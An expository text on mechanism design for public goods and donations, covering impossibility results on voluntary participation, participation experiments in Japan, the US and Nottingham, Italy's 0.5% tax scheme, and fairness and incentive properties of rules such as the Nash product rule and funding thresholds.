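If both agents join a Lindahl mechanism, each pays 4, keeps 6 and enjoys 8 units of the public good, for a utility of 6.73. An agent who stays out while the other joins keeps 10 and enjoys the 4 units that the other buys, for a utility of 6.93, so she stays out. If neither joins, there is no public good and both get 0. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, exactly one agent joins, and she gets only about 5.1.

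To persuade both to join, a mechanism would have to give each of them at least 6.93. Saijo and Yamato have a neat proof that this is impossible. Consider all the combinations of $x$ and $y$ for which $2x + y$ is at most 20. The best of them is 6 and 8, with a utility of 6.73. So anything worth 6.93 to agent $i$ must have $2x_i + y > 20$. Adding this up for both agents gives

$$2(x_1 + x_2 + y) > 40,$$

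so the mechanism would need more than 20 units of money in total, and the agents only have 20. The argument does not depend on how the mechanism works. It only requires that an agent who joins alone gets what is best for her, and that the mechanism does not use money that isn't there.

The 1999 results covered agents with identical preferences and wealth, and mechanisms that treat participants symmetrically and are efficient for them. Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods*, allowed the agents to differ. For preferences like those in the example, they examined how much the agent with the smallest bill must care about the public good for everyone to join a Lindahl mechanism. In a group of two, she must want to spend at least half of her wealth on it. The minimum share rises to about 80% in a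 group of three and 97% in a group of ten.

Suppose agents have the utility function $x + \beta_i \ln y$, where $\beta_i$ measures how much agent $i$ cares about the public good. When everyone else joins, an agent wants to join only if her $\beta_i$ is at least $e - 1 \approx 1.72$ times the sum of everyone else's. At most one agent in any group can meet that condition, so full participation is never an equilibrium. If there are at least two agents of each type, nobody wants to join when all the others do.

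Saijo and Yamato find that the voluntary contribution mechanism, in which participants just choose how much to give, has problems similar to those of Lindahl mechanisms, even though it isn't designed to be efficient. They also prove a more general result for any mechanism in which the others do not pay more when one more agent joins. Under such a mechanism, if she joins and pays 1, there is at most 1 more of the public good. If she wouldn't think that worth 1, given what the others would provide without her, she has no reason to join. This result covers many mechanisms, but not those in which other people match her contribution. Matching can make joining worthwhile, because 1 unit of her money then buys more than 1 unit of the public good.

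All of this assumes that the agents know each other's preferences and that each cares only about her own payoff. One can test whether people behave this way.

### What people do in the laboratory

Cason, Saijo and Yamato (2000), in *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments*, had 100 students play the participation game, 60 in Japan and 40 in the United States. They used two universities in each country to distinguish national differences from differences between campuses. The students played in pairs for 15 paid rounds, and no pair played together more than once.

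In each round, both students had 24 units of money and first said whether they would take part in funding a public good. They learned each other's answers, and those who had said yes then chose how much to give. Refusing therefore differed from simply giving nothing, because it was a visible commitment that the other student could respond to.

If both players took part and tried to maximize their own earnings, each would give 8 and earn 7,345 points. If only one took part, she would do best to give 11 and would earn 2,658, while the one who stayed out would earn 8,278. If neither took part, they would earn 706 each. This is a game of chicken, in which each player would like to be the one who stays out, but both earn the least if neither takes part. In one equilibrium, each player takes part 68% of the time. Cason and colleagues used this as their prediction because the students kept changing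 partners and could hardly agree on whose turn it was to pay.

The American students took part 69% of the time, almost exactly as predicted. The Japanese students took part 80% of the time, and their rate was above 68% in every round except the first. The gap between the countries was clearest in the last third of the rounds.

The students' responses to a partner who stayed out seem to explain the gap. In the United States, the student who took part alone gave 11, the best amount for her, in 77 of 122 cases. In Japan, she did so in only 43 of 136 cases and gave less in nearly all the others. Giving 7 instead of 11 reduced her own earnings by 448 points and those of the partner who had stayed out by 4,260. The table shows the effect on average earnings in the first five rounds.

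| | Predicted | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each student, if both take part | 7,345 | 6,570 | 7,167 |
| The one who takes part alone | 2,658 | 2,049 | 2,400 |
| The one who stays out alone | 8,278 | 4,795 | 7,279 |
| Each student, if neither takes part | 706 | 706 | 706 |

In Japan, students earned less by staying out whatever their partner did, while in the United States, a student whose partner took part still earned slightly more by staying out. By the last third of the experiment, spiteful behavior had led the Japanese pairs to earn a significantly larger share of the available money than the American pairs.

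Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2003), in *Non-Excludable Public Good Experiments*, studied how the Japanese students learned to take part by estimating how each student's decision depended on what she had earned from taking part and from staying out. In two of the three sessions, students were more likely to take part if it had paid relatively well the last time they tried it. Average earnings over all the earlier rounds did not predict their decisions in this way. So a student who had recently lost money by staying out tended to come back in, which fits the steady rise in participation.

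Cason and colleagues considered whether a well-known model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning less than others, could explain why people pay to punish strangers they will never meet again. Using Fehr and Schmidt's own estimates of how common such people are, the model predicts that students who take part alone will give 6.4 on average. The Japanese students gave 6.9. But the estimates came from European and North American data, and the American students in this experiment behaved more like people who care only about money. The model fits the Japanese students but not the Americans, whom it should fit best, so it can't explain why the two countries differ.

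These results don't show that spite solves the participation problem in general. A student who gives less in a pair hurts the person who refused to take part, but in a group of 20 she would also hurt 18 others, who may have done nothing wrong. Cason and colleagues note that punishment aimed at one individual is a special feature of two-person groups. Taking part also did not make the students generous. When both students in a pair took part, they mostly gave close to 8 each, although giving 12 each would have raised their earnings from 7,345 to 9,090.

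A right to refuse might itself make people cooperate, in two ways. People who want to cooperate may be more willing than free riders to enter a group, so those who enter would be more cooperative. Or the threat that others will leave may discourage free riding. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, compared these explanations in another experiment, with students at the University of Nottingham.

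The students played once, in pairs. Each had 20 tokens and could keep a token for 3 points or put it in a shared account, where it earned 2 points for each of the two players. If both kept everything, they got 60 points each, and if both shared everything, they got 80. A self-interested player would keep everything. There were three versions:

- In the baseline, everyone had to play. 68 students took part.
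- In the entry version, each student first chose between playing and a fixed payoff of 61. If either refused to play, both got 61. Of 92 students, 68 ended up in pairs that played.
- In the exit version, 68 students made their contributions first. They then saw what the other had given, and either of them could cancel the game, in which case both got 61.

Students contributed 22% of their tokens in both the baseline and the entry version, and 47% in the exit version. Between the baseline and the exit version, the share who contributed nothing fell from 43% to 25%, and the share who contributed everything rose from 6% to 24%.

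Perhaps the option to stay out had no effect in the entry version because 61 points was too little to tempt free riders to take it. To test this, Nosenzo and Tufano ran it again with 154 new students and a fixed payoff of 70 points for staying out. Half of the students declined to play, but the rest still contributed only about 22%. Willingness to enter did not seem to depend on whether a student had cooperated in an earlier game or on how cooperative she expected others to be, so there was no reason to expect those who entered to be more cooperative than those who stayed out.

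The exit option worked as a threat. Students who canceled the game did so mainly to retaliate against free riders, and the others seem to have expected this. The 47% includes contributions that a cancellation later undid, so less than that reached the shared account. The entry result may depend on details of the setting, since Nosenzo and Tufano mention a 1993 experiment by John Orbell and Robyn Dawes in which an entry option did increase cooperation.

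The exit option also differs from the refusal that Saijo and Yamato study. When a student in Nottingham canceled the game, the free rider lost the shared account too. In the experiment in Japan and the United States, a student who refused kept all of her money and still benefited from whatever her partner paid for. The Nottingham result is therefore more relevant to a business partnership, which one partner can dissolve, than to a park that stays open to people who never paid for it.

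## Donations to projects that can absorb any amount

The students in the participation game gained by staying out because they kept the money they did not give. A donor with earmarked money gains nothing by keeping it, since she means to give it away. She would refuse to join a common scheme only if she could direct the money better herself. If every project can use any amount, there is an efficient rule under which she cannot do better alone, at least when she simply approves of some projects and not others.

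### Italy's 0.5%

The Italian tax scheme described earlier, the *cinque per mille* ("five per thousand"), has grown a good deal since 2017. According to Il Post's *A chi sono andati i soldi del 5 per mille* (2026), about 18.5 million people signed up for it in their 2025 tax returns, and 15.7 million of them named a beneficiary. As a result, almost 96,000 organizations will receive more than 602 million euros, the highest total in the scheme's twenty years. If a taxpayer doesn't sign, the state keeps her 0.5%.

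A cap on the total has sometimes weakened the reason to sign. Ferraro (2026) calculates in *A chi vanno i fondi del 5 per mille?* that taxpayers assigned 604 million euros in the round that paid out in 2025, but the budget law allowed only 525 million, so the state kept 79 million. If the state scales all choices down proportionally, a signature worth 30 euros adds only about 26 to a small organization's income. The government has since raised the cap to 610 million, just above the latest total.

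Brandl and colleagues worry instead that the tax form collects too little information. Each taxpayer can name only one organization, though she might be happy to support several. Suppose Anna would gladly fund the hospice or the food bank, Bruno would gladly fund the library or the food bank, and each has 1 to direct. If Anna names the hospice and Bruno the library, each sees 1 go to a cause they approve of, but if both named the food bank, each would see 2. They can't learn from the form that they both approve of the food bank.

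### Two guarantees

Suppose the tax office let people list all the organizations they approve of. It would then need a rule for dividing the money. Let $C_i$ be donor $i$'s contribution and $f(C)$ the rule's division of the pool when the contributions are $C$. Donor $i$'s utility $u_i$ is the total amount that goes to projects she approves of, whoever gave it.

Brandl and colleagues call a rule contribution incentive-compatible if an extra unit from any donor raises the spending on her approved projects by at least one unit. For any extra amount $\varepsilon > 0$,

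$$u_i(f(C_{-i},\, C_i + \varepsilon)) \;\ge\; u_i(f(C_{-i},\, C_i)) + \varepsilon,$$

where $C_{-i}$ stands for the others' contributions, which stay the same.

This is a participation constraint with a demanding outside option. To see which one, compare giving $C_i$ with giving nothing:

$$u_i(f(C)) \;\ge\; u_i(f(C_{-i})) + C_i.$$

The right-hand side is what her projects would get if she free rode on the others' donations, plus the donation she could then send them directly. A rule that passes this test also satisfies minimal return, since at least $C_i$ always goes to projects she approves of.

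The test also suits some people whose money isn't earmarked. If a donor values a unit spent on her approved projects as much as a unit she keeps, the condition makes giving her whole budget a dominant strategy. The condition would not have helped the two villages that wanted to light their road, because each valued a unit of lighting at only 0.75.

A division of the pool is decomposable if we can split it into one part per donor, so that each part equals the donor's contribution and goes only to projects she approves of. This matters most when nobody collects the money and the rule is only used to advise donors where to send it, because a donor will probably ignore advice to fund a project she has no use for. Brandl and colleagues prove that a division is decomposable if and only if, for every group of donors, the projects that at least one member approves of receive at least as much as the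 group gave.

Neither property implies the other. Consider a rule that sends each donor's money to the least popular project she approves of, and splits it evenly if there is a tie. Donor 1 approves of projects $a$ and $b$, and when she is the only donor, half a unit of her money goes to each. Then donor 2, who approves only of $a$, adds 1. This makes $a$ more popular than $b$, so all of donor 1's money moves to $b$. Donor 2 has paid 1 to raise spending on $a$ from 0.5 to 1. The result is decomposable because each donor's money goes only to projects she approves of, but donor 2 would have done better to give on her own.

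The reverse case needs three donors with 1 each. Donors 1 and 2 both approve of $a$, and only donor 3 approves of $d$. The rule spends 1 of donors 1 and 2's money on $a$ and the other 1 on $d$. If donor 1 or donor 2 stayed out, the other's money would go to a project the absent donor does not approve of. Each therefore gains exactly 1 by giving 1, as contribution incentive-compatibility requires. But together they gave 2, and only 1 went to anything they approve of.

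### Simple rules that fail

The simplest way to respect donors' wishes is to split each gift evenly among the projects the donor approves of. Each extra unit then goes where the donor wants it and does not affect anyone else's money, so the rule has both properties. But it is inefficient. Together, Anna and Bruno would give 0.5 to the hospice, 0.5 to the library and 1 to the food bank, so 1.5 would go to causes each approves of. If they gave everything to the food bank, that amount would be 2 for both.

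A planner could instead maximize total welfare, the sum of everyone's utility. This is efficient, but it can drive donors away. Suppose that two donors like only project $a$, one likes only project $b$, and each gives 1. Each unit benefits two people if spent on $a$ but only one if spent on $b$, so the planner spends all 3 on $a$. The third donor gets no benefit from her contribution and would rather give it to $b$ herself.

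A compromise due to Conal Duddy, the conditional utilitarian rule, maximizes total welfare while spending each donor's money only on projects she approves of. In practice, her money goes to the most popular of them. This rule has both properties, and it is also strategyproof, but it is not efficient. Suppose seven donors give 1 each, and that

- donor 1 approves of $x$ and $z$,
- donor 2 approves of $y$ and $z$,
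- donors 3 and 4 approve of $x$ and $w$,
- donors 5 and 6 approve of $y$ and $w$,
- donor 7 approves only of $w$.

Project $w$ has five supporters, $x$ and $y$ have three each, and $z$ has two. So donor 1's money goes to $x$, donor 2's to $y$ and everyone else's to $w$. Moving the two units spent on $x$ and $y$ to $z$ and $w$, one to each, would leave the first six donors exactly as well off, while donor 7 would see 6 spent on $w$ instead of 5.

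### The Nash product rule

The rule that Brandl and colleagues recommend maximizes the product of the donors' utilities, with each utility raised to the power of the donor's contribution:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \prod_i u_i(\delta)^{C_i},$$

where $\delta$ ranges over all the ways to divide the pool. In the example with three donors, this means choosing $a$ and $b$ with $a + b = 3$ so that $a \cdot a \cdot b$ is as large as possible. The answer is 2 for project $a$ and 1 for project $b$, which gives a product of 4. Putting everything on $a$ gives a product of 0, because the third donor's utility is 0. So the rule never leaves a contributor with nothing.

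The exponents give larger donors more influence. If one donor gave 9 for $a$ and another gave 1 for $b$, the rule without the exponents would divide the 10 equally between $a$ and $b$. With them, $a$ gets 9 and $b$ gets 1.

The main theorem in *Funding Public Projects* is that the Nash product rule is efficient, decomposable and contribution incentive-compatible. Efficiency is immediate, because a change that helped some contributor and hurt none would raise the product. (Efficiency in this model counts only people who contribute.)

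The other two properties take more work. At the best division $\delta$, moving a little money from one funded project to another cannot raise the product, and from this it follows that

$$\sum_i \frac{C_i\, u_i(x)}{u_i(\delta)} = 1 \quad \text{for every funded project } x,$$

where $u_i(x)$ is 1 if donor $i$ approves of $x$ and 0 otherwise. For a project that gets no money, the sum is at most 1. Now multiply the equation by $\delta(x)$, the amount that $x$ receives:

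$$\delta(x) = \sum_i C_i \cdot \frac{\delta(x)\,u_i(x)}{u_i(\delta)}.$$

The right-hand side divides the cost of $x$ among the donors. The fraction is the share of donor $i$'s utility that comes from $x$, so she pays for each project in proportion to the utility she gets from it. She pays nothing toward a project she does not approve of, and her payments add up to $C_i$. The division is therefore decomposable. A donor who knows the totals can work out her own payments without knowing anyone else's preferences.

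The same condition shows that the result is in the core, meaning no group could make all its members better off by pooling only its own money. Suppose a group that contributed $C_S$ in total had such a plan. Then $u_i(\text{plan})/u_i(\delta)$ would exceed 1 for each member, so the sum of these ratios, weighted by contributions, would exceed $C_S$. But each unit the group spends adds at most 1 to that sum, so the sum cannot exceed $C_S$.

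Donors can also reach the Nash division without a central office. In each round, everyone divides her contribution in proportion to the utility that each project gave her in the round before. If Anna and Bruno start with even splits, the food bank gets 1 in the first round, then 1.33, 1.6 and 1.78, approaching 2. *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps* (Kroer and Peters, 2025) proves that, for $m$ projects, the error after $t$ rounds shrinks at a rate of $\log(m)/t$. The paper also describes the Nash division as a Lindahl equilibrium, which means that personal prices like those of a Lindahl mechanism can produce it.

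### Why an extra unit is never lost

Contribution incentive-compatibility is the hardest property to prove. To prove it, Brandl and colleagues track how the best division changes as one donor's contribution grows and estimate how fast her utility rises.

Let $P$ be the size of the pool and $s$ the share of it that goes to projects the donor approves of.

1. Suppose she adds a tiny amount $dc$. This gives her utility slightly more weight in the product, so the rule should shift some money toward her projects.
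2. Consider one possible shift, which raises spending on each of her projects by a small fraction $t$ and cuts the other projects in proportion. It adds $t \cdot dc$ to the logarithm of the product through her extra weight.
3. The shift also has a cost. Since the old division was the best one, small changes to it have no first-order effect on the old product. The loss is of second order, at most $\frac{1}{2}\frac{s}{1-s}Pt^2$.
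4. The gain minus this loss is largest when $t = \frac{(1-s)\,dc}{sP}$, which raises $s$ by $\frac{1-s}{P}\,dc$.
5. The rule may prefer some other shift. But Brandl and colleagues show that any shift that is best for the new product must raise $s$ by at least that much.

The money that goes to projects she does not approve of is $(1-s)P$. When she gives another unit, $P$ grows by 1, which alone would raise this amount by $1-s$. But $s$ also grows by at least $(1-s)/P$, which lowers the amount by at least as much. Adding up these small steps shows that this amount never rises as she gives more, so her projects get at least the whole extra unit. They can get more because her gift can attract other people's money, as Bruno's approval of the food bank attracts Anna's.

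Brandl and colleagues knew of no other efficient rule with this property for any number of projects. They suspected that none exists but could not prove it.

A city that divides a fixed budget by vote can use a weaker guarantee, strict participation, which requires that voting leave a voter strictly better off than abstaining unless all the money already goes to projects she approves of. Suppose two people like $a$, one likes $b$, and the budget is 3. A rule that maximizes the sum of the square roots of people's utilities spends 2.4 on $a$ and 0.6 on $b$. If the third person abstained, all 3 would go to $a$, so she gains by voting. But if each person had contributed 1 to the budget, she would have paid 1 to get 0.6 spent on $b$.

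Strict participation requires only that an agent's projects get a larger share of her money than they were getting of everyone else's, while contribution incentive-compatibility requires that they get all of her money. Many rules that maximize a sum of the form $\sum_i g(u_i)$ satisfy strict participation, but Brandl and colleagues point out that only the Nash product rule among them also satisfies contribution incentive-compatibility. In a city budget, a voter has no share that she could take elsewhere, so strict participation is enough.

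### Donors with a favorite

The theorem also holds when donors value some approved projects more than others, but its guarantees are then weaker because they concern the total spent on projects a donor likes at all, even if she likes one much more than another. Suppose donor 1 likes only $a$, while donor 2 values a unit spent on $a$ at 1 and a unit spent on $b$ at 3. Each gives 1. The Nash product rule spends 1.5 on $a$ and 0.5 on $b$, so donor 2's utility is $1.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 3$. If she stayed out and gave her unit directly to $b$, donor 1's unit would still go to $a$, and donor 2's utility would be $1 + 3 = 4$.

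Brandl and colleagues consider two stronger guarantees based on each donor's favorite project and find that both conflict with efficiency. The stronger form of decomposability requires each donor's money to go only to her favorite. Suppose two donors give one unit each. Each has a pet project worth 1.2 per unit to her and nothing to the other donor, and a compromise project is worth 1 per unit to both. Each donor gets a utility of 1.2 if both fund their pet projects and 2 if both fund the compromise. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each would rather fund her pet project whatever the other does.

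The stronger form of contribution incentive-compatibility requires that each donor do at least as well by contributing as by staying out and giving her money to her favorite project. For example, suppose there are three donors with 1 each, three pet projects worth 1.8 per unit to the donors who favor them, and a compromise project worth 1 per unit to everyone.

1. An efficient rule funds at most one pet project. If it funded two, it could move a little money from each to the compromise. Each of their fans would lose 1.8 for every 2 she gained, and the third donor would gain too.
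2. So when all three give, at least two pet projects get nothing. Call the fan of one of them donor 3.
3. If only the other two give, at least one of *their* pet projects gets nothing. Its fan must still have a utility of at least 1.8, which can only come from the compromise. So the compromise gets at least 1.8, and donor 3 has at least that much utility without giving anything.
4. When donor 3 joins, her utility must rise by another 1.8, to at least 3.6. That too can only come from the compromise, but the pool is only 3.

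How much this matters depends on whether donors can fund projects on their own. Donors to charities usually can, but neighbors who share a courtyard may find it harder to hire a gardener without one another, and an Italian taxpayer can direct her 0.5% only through the tax form.

### Donors who misreport

The Nash product rule gives people a reason to contribute, but no reason to be honest about which projects they like. Suppose four donors give 1 each. The table shows what happens if donor 1, who likes $a$ and $b$, says that she likes only $b$.

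| | Everyone honest | Donor 1 hides her approval of $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 2, 0, 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Utility of donor 1 (likes $a$ and $b$) | 2 | 2.5 |
| Utility of donor 2 (likes $a$) | 2 | 1 |
| Utility of donor 3 (likes $b$ and $c$) | 2 | 3 |
| Utility of donor 4 (likes $c$) | 2 | 1.5 |

Donor 2 pays for $a$ anyway, so donor 1 can leave it to her. Donor 1's own money goes to $b$ and causes half of donor 3's money to go there too. This is free riding again, but through what people report instead of what they pay.

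Choosing another efficient rule would not solve the problem. Aanund Hylland showed in 1980 that every efficient rule can be manipulated by misreporting, except a dictatorship, which follows one person's wishes. If people only approve or disapprove of projects, no strategyproof and efficient rule guarantees every voter that some money will go to a project she approves of.

The damage may be limited, though. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) study how much a voter can gain by lying when the budget is fixed and every voter has equal weight. Under the Nash product rule, she can at most double her utility. Under a rule that favors the worst-off voter, the maximum factor by which she can increase it grows in proportion to the number of projects, and under two other fair rules, in proportion to the number of voters.

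They also show that no rule can get below 2 if it guarantees average fair share. Average fair share means that whenever the members of a group all approve of some project, the average member sees at least the group's share of the budget go to projects she likes. In simulations of the Nash product rule, some voter could gain by lying in almost every case, but never by much. A voter also has to know a lot about other people's preferences to find a lie that works, so many may not bother.

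### Donors who want every cause funded

In the models so far, donors don't care how their money is split among the projects they approve of. In *Coordinating Charitable Donations*, Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2023) describe a donor who gives 900 dollars and supports charities A, B and C, and another who gives 100 dollars and supports C and D. If both care only about total spending on the charities they support, the only efficient outcome is to give all 1,000 dollars to C. Many donors would object to A, B and D getting nothing.

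Brandt and colleagues assume instead that a donor cares about whichever of her charities is worst off relative to its importance to her. If $v_{i,x}$ is the weight that donor $i$ gives to charity $x$, her utility is

$$u_i(\delta) = \min_{x:\, v_{i,x} > 0} \frac{\delta(x)}{v_{i,x}}.$$

When donors have Leontief preferences, the equilibrium distribution rule divides the money so that no donor could raise her utility by moving her own contribution, given where the others' money goes. Brandt and colleagues prove that exactly one such division always exists, that it is efficient, and that it maximizes the Nash product of the donors' utilities.

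In the example, A, B and C get 300 each and D gets 100. The first donor funds A, B and C equally. The second gives everything to D because C already has 300.

Another example concerns concentration, a feature of the Italian scheme. Ferraro reports that a hundred organizations receive more than half of the money and four receive 20%. Brandt and colleagues imagine ten donors with 30 dollars each. All of them support the same charity for a common disease, and each also supports a different charity for a rare disease, which she values half as much.

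| | Common disease | Each rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| Each donor names one charity | 300 | 0 |
| Each donor splits her gift 2 to 1 | 200 | 10 |
| Equilibrium distribution rule | 50 | 25 |

Only the equilibrium distribution rule gives the common disease twice as much as each rare one, as every donor wants.

The rule is also group-strategyproof. No group of donors can misreport preferences or hold back money in a way that helps one of them and hurts none. The proof rests on the fact that, in equilibrium, each donor pays only for her critical charities, the ones that are worst off by her measure. It goes like this:

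1. Suppose that some group could gain by misreporting, and take the largest such group.
2. For its members to be better off, their critical charities must receive more in total.
3. The group is not giving more than before, so somebody outside it must now be giving more to one of those charities.
4. That person only gives to charities that are critical for her. Since this one has at least as much money as before, she is at least as well off as before.
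5. So she could join the group without spoiling its success, which contradicts the assumption that it was the largest.

A donor who gives more is also strictly better off. If she increases the pool by 10%, her utility grows by at least 10%.

This is possible because of the assumption that money for one charity can never make up for a shortage at another. Under the Nash product rule with ordinary approvals, donor 1 gained by hiding her approval of $a$ because extra money for $b$ outweighed the loss to $a$. A donor with Leontief preferences would not accept that trade.

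The result fails if the assumption is weakened slightly. Suppose two donors give 6 each. The first supports charities $a$ and $b$, the second supports $b$ and $c$, and each cares about the product of what her two charities receive. (These are Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which a donor still wants balance but will accept some imbalance for a larger total.) In equilibrium, each charity gets 4, so both donors have a utility of 16. This is inefficient, since giving 3 to $a$, 6 to $b$ and 3 to $c$ would raise both utilities to 18. The first donor can also gain by misreporting. If she claims to support only $a$, then $a$ gets 6, $b$ and $c$ get 3 each, and her utility rises to 18.

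Leontief preferences are also extreme. If a foundation gave a million dollars to A alone, the first donor in the earlier example would consider herself no better off, because B and C would still have 300 each. Few donors feel exactly this way. The assumption seems most reasonable for a donor who wants none of her causes neglected, and least reasonable for one who lists several charities because she sees them as interchangeable.

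Brandt, Greger and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences*, find a similar contrast when voters propose ideal ways to divide a public budget. If a voter's dissatisfaction is the sum of the differences between the actual and ideal amounts, no rule for three or more projects is efficient, strategyproof and proportional. A rule is proportional if, when each voter wants to fund only one project, each project's share of the budget equals its share of the voters. With Leontief preferences, the Nash product rule is the only one that is group-strategyproof and satisfies a fairness condition based on the core.

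### When charities fill up

Many charities can use only a limited amount of money. Kroer and Peters point out that this limit is often why donors want to coordinate, and that the Nash product rule loses its fairness properties when projects have caps.

Suppose three donors give 1 each. Donors 1 and 3 both like $a$, which can use at most 1. Donor 1 also likes $b$, donor 3 also likes $d$, and donor 2 likes only $c$. Maximizing the product of utilities subject to the cap gives 1 to $a$, 1.33 to $c$, and 0.33 each to $b$ and $d$, so each donor has utility 1.33. But donors 1 and 3 have paid for part of $c$, which neither of them likes. With their own 2, they could have given 1 to $a$ and 0.5 each to $b$ and $d$, for a utility of 1.5 each. So the outcome is neither decomposable nor in the core. Donors 1 and 3 would be better off than donor 2 because they share a project, and maximizing the product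 moves some of their money to $c$ until all three utilities are equal.

With a cap, a Lindahl equilibrium is no longer the same as the Nash division. Here one such equilibrium gives 1 to $a$, 1 to $c$, and 0.5 each to $b$ and $d$. A Lindahl equilibrium is always in the core, but nobody knew an efficient way to compute one with caps until Kroer and Peters found an optimization problem whose solutions are always Lindahl equilibria. The problem tracks how much each donor pays toward each project and lets her pay only for projects she values, so every solution is decomposable. They solved it for large instances with real data from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on part of a city's spending. No rule can fully satisfy contribution incentive-compatibility with caps, because once all of a donor's projects are full, her next unit has to go somewhere else.

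A donor's gift can also end up paying for other services if the government responds to it. In *Fiscal Commitment and the Additionality of Philanthropy* (2026), donors give to public services, and the government then reallocates its own budget among them. It promises each service at least its original funding plus a fixed fraction of the gifts to it. When a service receives more than this minimum, a gift of 1 raises its funding by less than 1, and the rest in effect pays for other services.

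A donor will still give all she has, whatever the others do, if the weight she puts on the logarithm of her service's funding exceeds the public budget plus everything the donors could give. So a person can be willing to give even when part of her gift is lost to her, if she cares enough about the rest. Contribution incentive-compatibility makes giving worthwhile for people who care less.

Minimums cause more problems than maximums. In the Italian scheme, an organization due less than 100 euros gets nothing, and its money goes to others in the same category. Ferraro counts 1,076 organizations that received nothing for this reason. This minimum has little effect on a scheme that pays out hundreds of millions, but the guarantees of the Nash product rule no longer hold when projects have large fixed costs, as bridges do.

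## Why minimum funding thresholds complicate the definition

A hospice can use 10 euros, so a donor who dislikes a common scheme can give to the hospice directly. She cannot do the same for a well that costs 4,000 euros. If 100 donors each have 50 euros to give and all want the well, they have more than enough together, but one donor's 50 euros do nothing toward it unless others give too. It is therefore not obvious what a scheme must offer a donor so that she is no worse off for joining.

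Aziz and Ganguly built their model for cases like this. Each project $c$ has a funding threshold equal to its cost $w(c)$, so it goes ahead only if contributions cover that cost in full. The mechanism funds a set of projects $S$ and charges each agent $i$ a payment $x_i$, up to her budget $b_i$, so that the payments together cover the cost of $S$. As before, $A_i$ is the set of projects she approves, and her utility $u_i(S)$ is the total cost of the funded projects in $A_i$.

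Individual rationality is harder to define in this model because projects are indivisible and the mechanism may charge an agent only part of her budget. Suppose a donor has a budget of 10 and approves of a single project. If the project could absorb any amount, she would pay 10, and she could also give it 10 by herself. If it costs exactly 7, she can fund it alone but has no use for the other 3, and if others contribute, the mechanism may charge her only 2. If it costs 12, she can achieve nothing alone. Because her budget, her payment and what she could achieve alone can all differ when the project has a fixed cost, a participation constraint must be defined in terms of one of them.

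### Four requirements

Aziz and Ganguly define, among others, these four:

- **Minimal return:** $u_i(S) \ge x_i$, so an agent's projects get at least what she paid.
- **The fund-alone test:** $u_i(S) \ge \max\{w(S') : S' \subseteq A_i,\ w(S') \le b_i\}$. She does at least as well as she could by spending her budget alone. This is the autarky baseline for earmarked money, and it is the requirement that Aziz and Ganguly call individual rationality.
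- **Decomposability** (their "implementability"): each agent pays only for projects she approves, and each funded project now has to receive exactly its cost.
- **The core:** no group of agents could pool their budgets and fund a set of projects that every member strictly prefers.

Decomposability implies minimal return, because if all of an agent's money goes to funded projects she approves, those projects receive at least as much as she contributed.

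The converse is false. Suppose X costs 30 and Y costs 10. Agents 1 and 2 have 20 each and approve only of X, while agent 3 has 5 and approves only of Y. A mechanism could fund both projects by having agents 1 and 2 pay 17.5 each and agent 3 pay 5. Each agent pays less than the total spent on the project they approve of, so minimal return holds. But agents 1 and 2 together pay 35 when X costs only 30, and the other 5 goes to Y, which neither of them approves of.

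Any outcome in the core passes the fund-alone test, because a single agent counts as a group. If she could do better with only her own budget, she would have an objection.

Minimal return and the fund-alone test are independent, as two cases show. In both, project X costs 20 and project Y costs 10.

In one example, agent 1 has 20 and approves of both projects, while agent 2 has 5 and approves only of Y. A mechanism that favors the worst-off agent funds Y, because X would give agent 2 no utility. If each agent pays 5, both get a utility of 10, and minimal return holds. But agent 1 could have funded X alone for a utility of 20, so the outcome fails the fund-alone test.

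In the other example, agent 1 has 25 and approves only of X, and agent 2 has 5 and approves only of Y. The mechanism takes all the money and funds both projects, spending 20 on X and 10 on Y. Agent 1 could have funded X alone, and agent 2 could have funded nothing alone, so the outcome passes the fund-alone test. But agent 1 pays 25 and only 20 goes to a project she approves of, so minimal return fails. The outcome is also in the core, which ignores who pays, because both projects are funded and no group could do better.

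### A test that every outcome can pass

The fund-alone test is too weak for the 100 donors who want the well. None of them can fund anything alone, so the right-hand side of the inequality is 0 for everyone, and every outcome passes. That includes funding nothing, or taking all 5,000 to build a statue that one of them likes.

Minimal return rules out the statue, because 99 donors would each pay 50 for something they have no use for. But it still allows a scheme to fund nothing, because it guarantees no return to donors who pay nothing. A scheme could therefore meet both requirements and leave all 100 donors without the well.

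The fund-alone test also rules out no outcome when every project costs more than any one budget, because no agent could fund a project alone. Aziz and Ganguly observe that the test is "often easily satisfied" when crowdfunding projects are expensive. In the crowdfunding cases they simulate, budgets go up to 400 and costs start at 1,000, so every outcome passes.

The guarantee also jumps at the threshold. A donor with 3,999 has a baseline of 0, while a donor with 4,000 is guaranteed at least 4,000 in spending on projects she approves. For the same reason, no mechanism can satisfy contribution incentive-compatibility here. If a sole donor's budget grows from 3,998 to 3,999, no project she approves can be funded in either case, so the extra unit does not benefit her.

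The test rules out some outcomes when projects are cheaper. Suppose that W and X cost 3 each, Y costs 5 and Z costs 10. Agent 1 has 6 and approves of W, X and Y, and agent 2 has 11 and approves of Y and Z. Funding Y and Z gives the highest total utility, 20, and the agents could pay for them with 4 and 11. This outcome is decomposable, but it fails the test because agent 1 gets a utility of 5 and could have had 6 by buying W and X alone. The only outcome that passes is to fund W, X and Z, for a total utility of 16.

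An agent's baseline is easy to find in that example but not in general. Suppose a donor has 100 and approves of projects that cost 53, 44, 38, 27 and 19. If she goes through them from most to least expensive and funds each one she can still afford, she spends 97. She does better by funding the projects that cost 53, 27 and 19, for a total of 99.

Finding the best combination is the subset-sum problem, which is to find the subset of a list of numbers with the largest total that does not exceed a limit. It is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Aziz and Ganguly prove that computing an outcome that passes the fund-alone test is NP-hard too, by turning any subset-sum problem into a case with a single agent. Each number becomes the cost of a project she approves, and the limit becomes her budget. Aziz and colleagues report the same difficulty for the corresponding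 test under quasi-linear utility.

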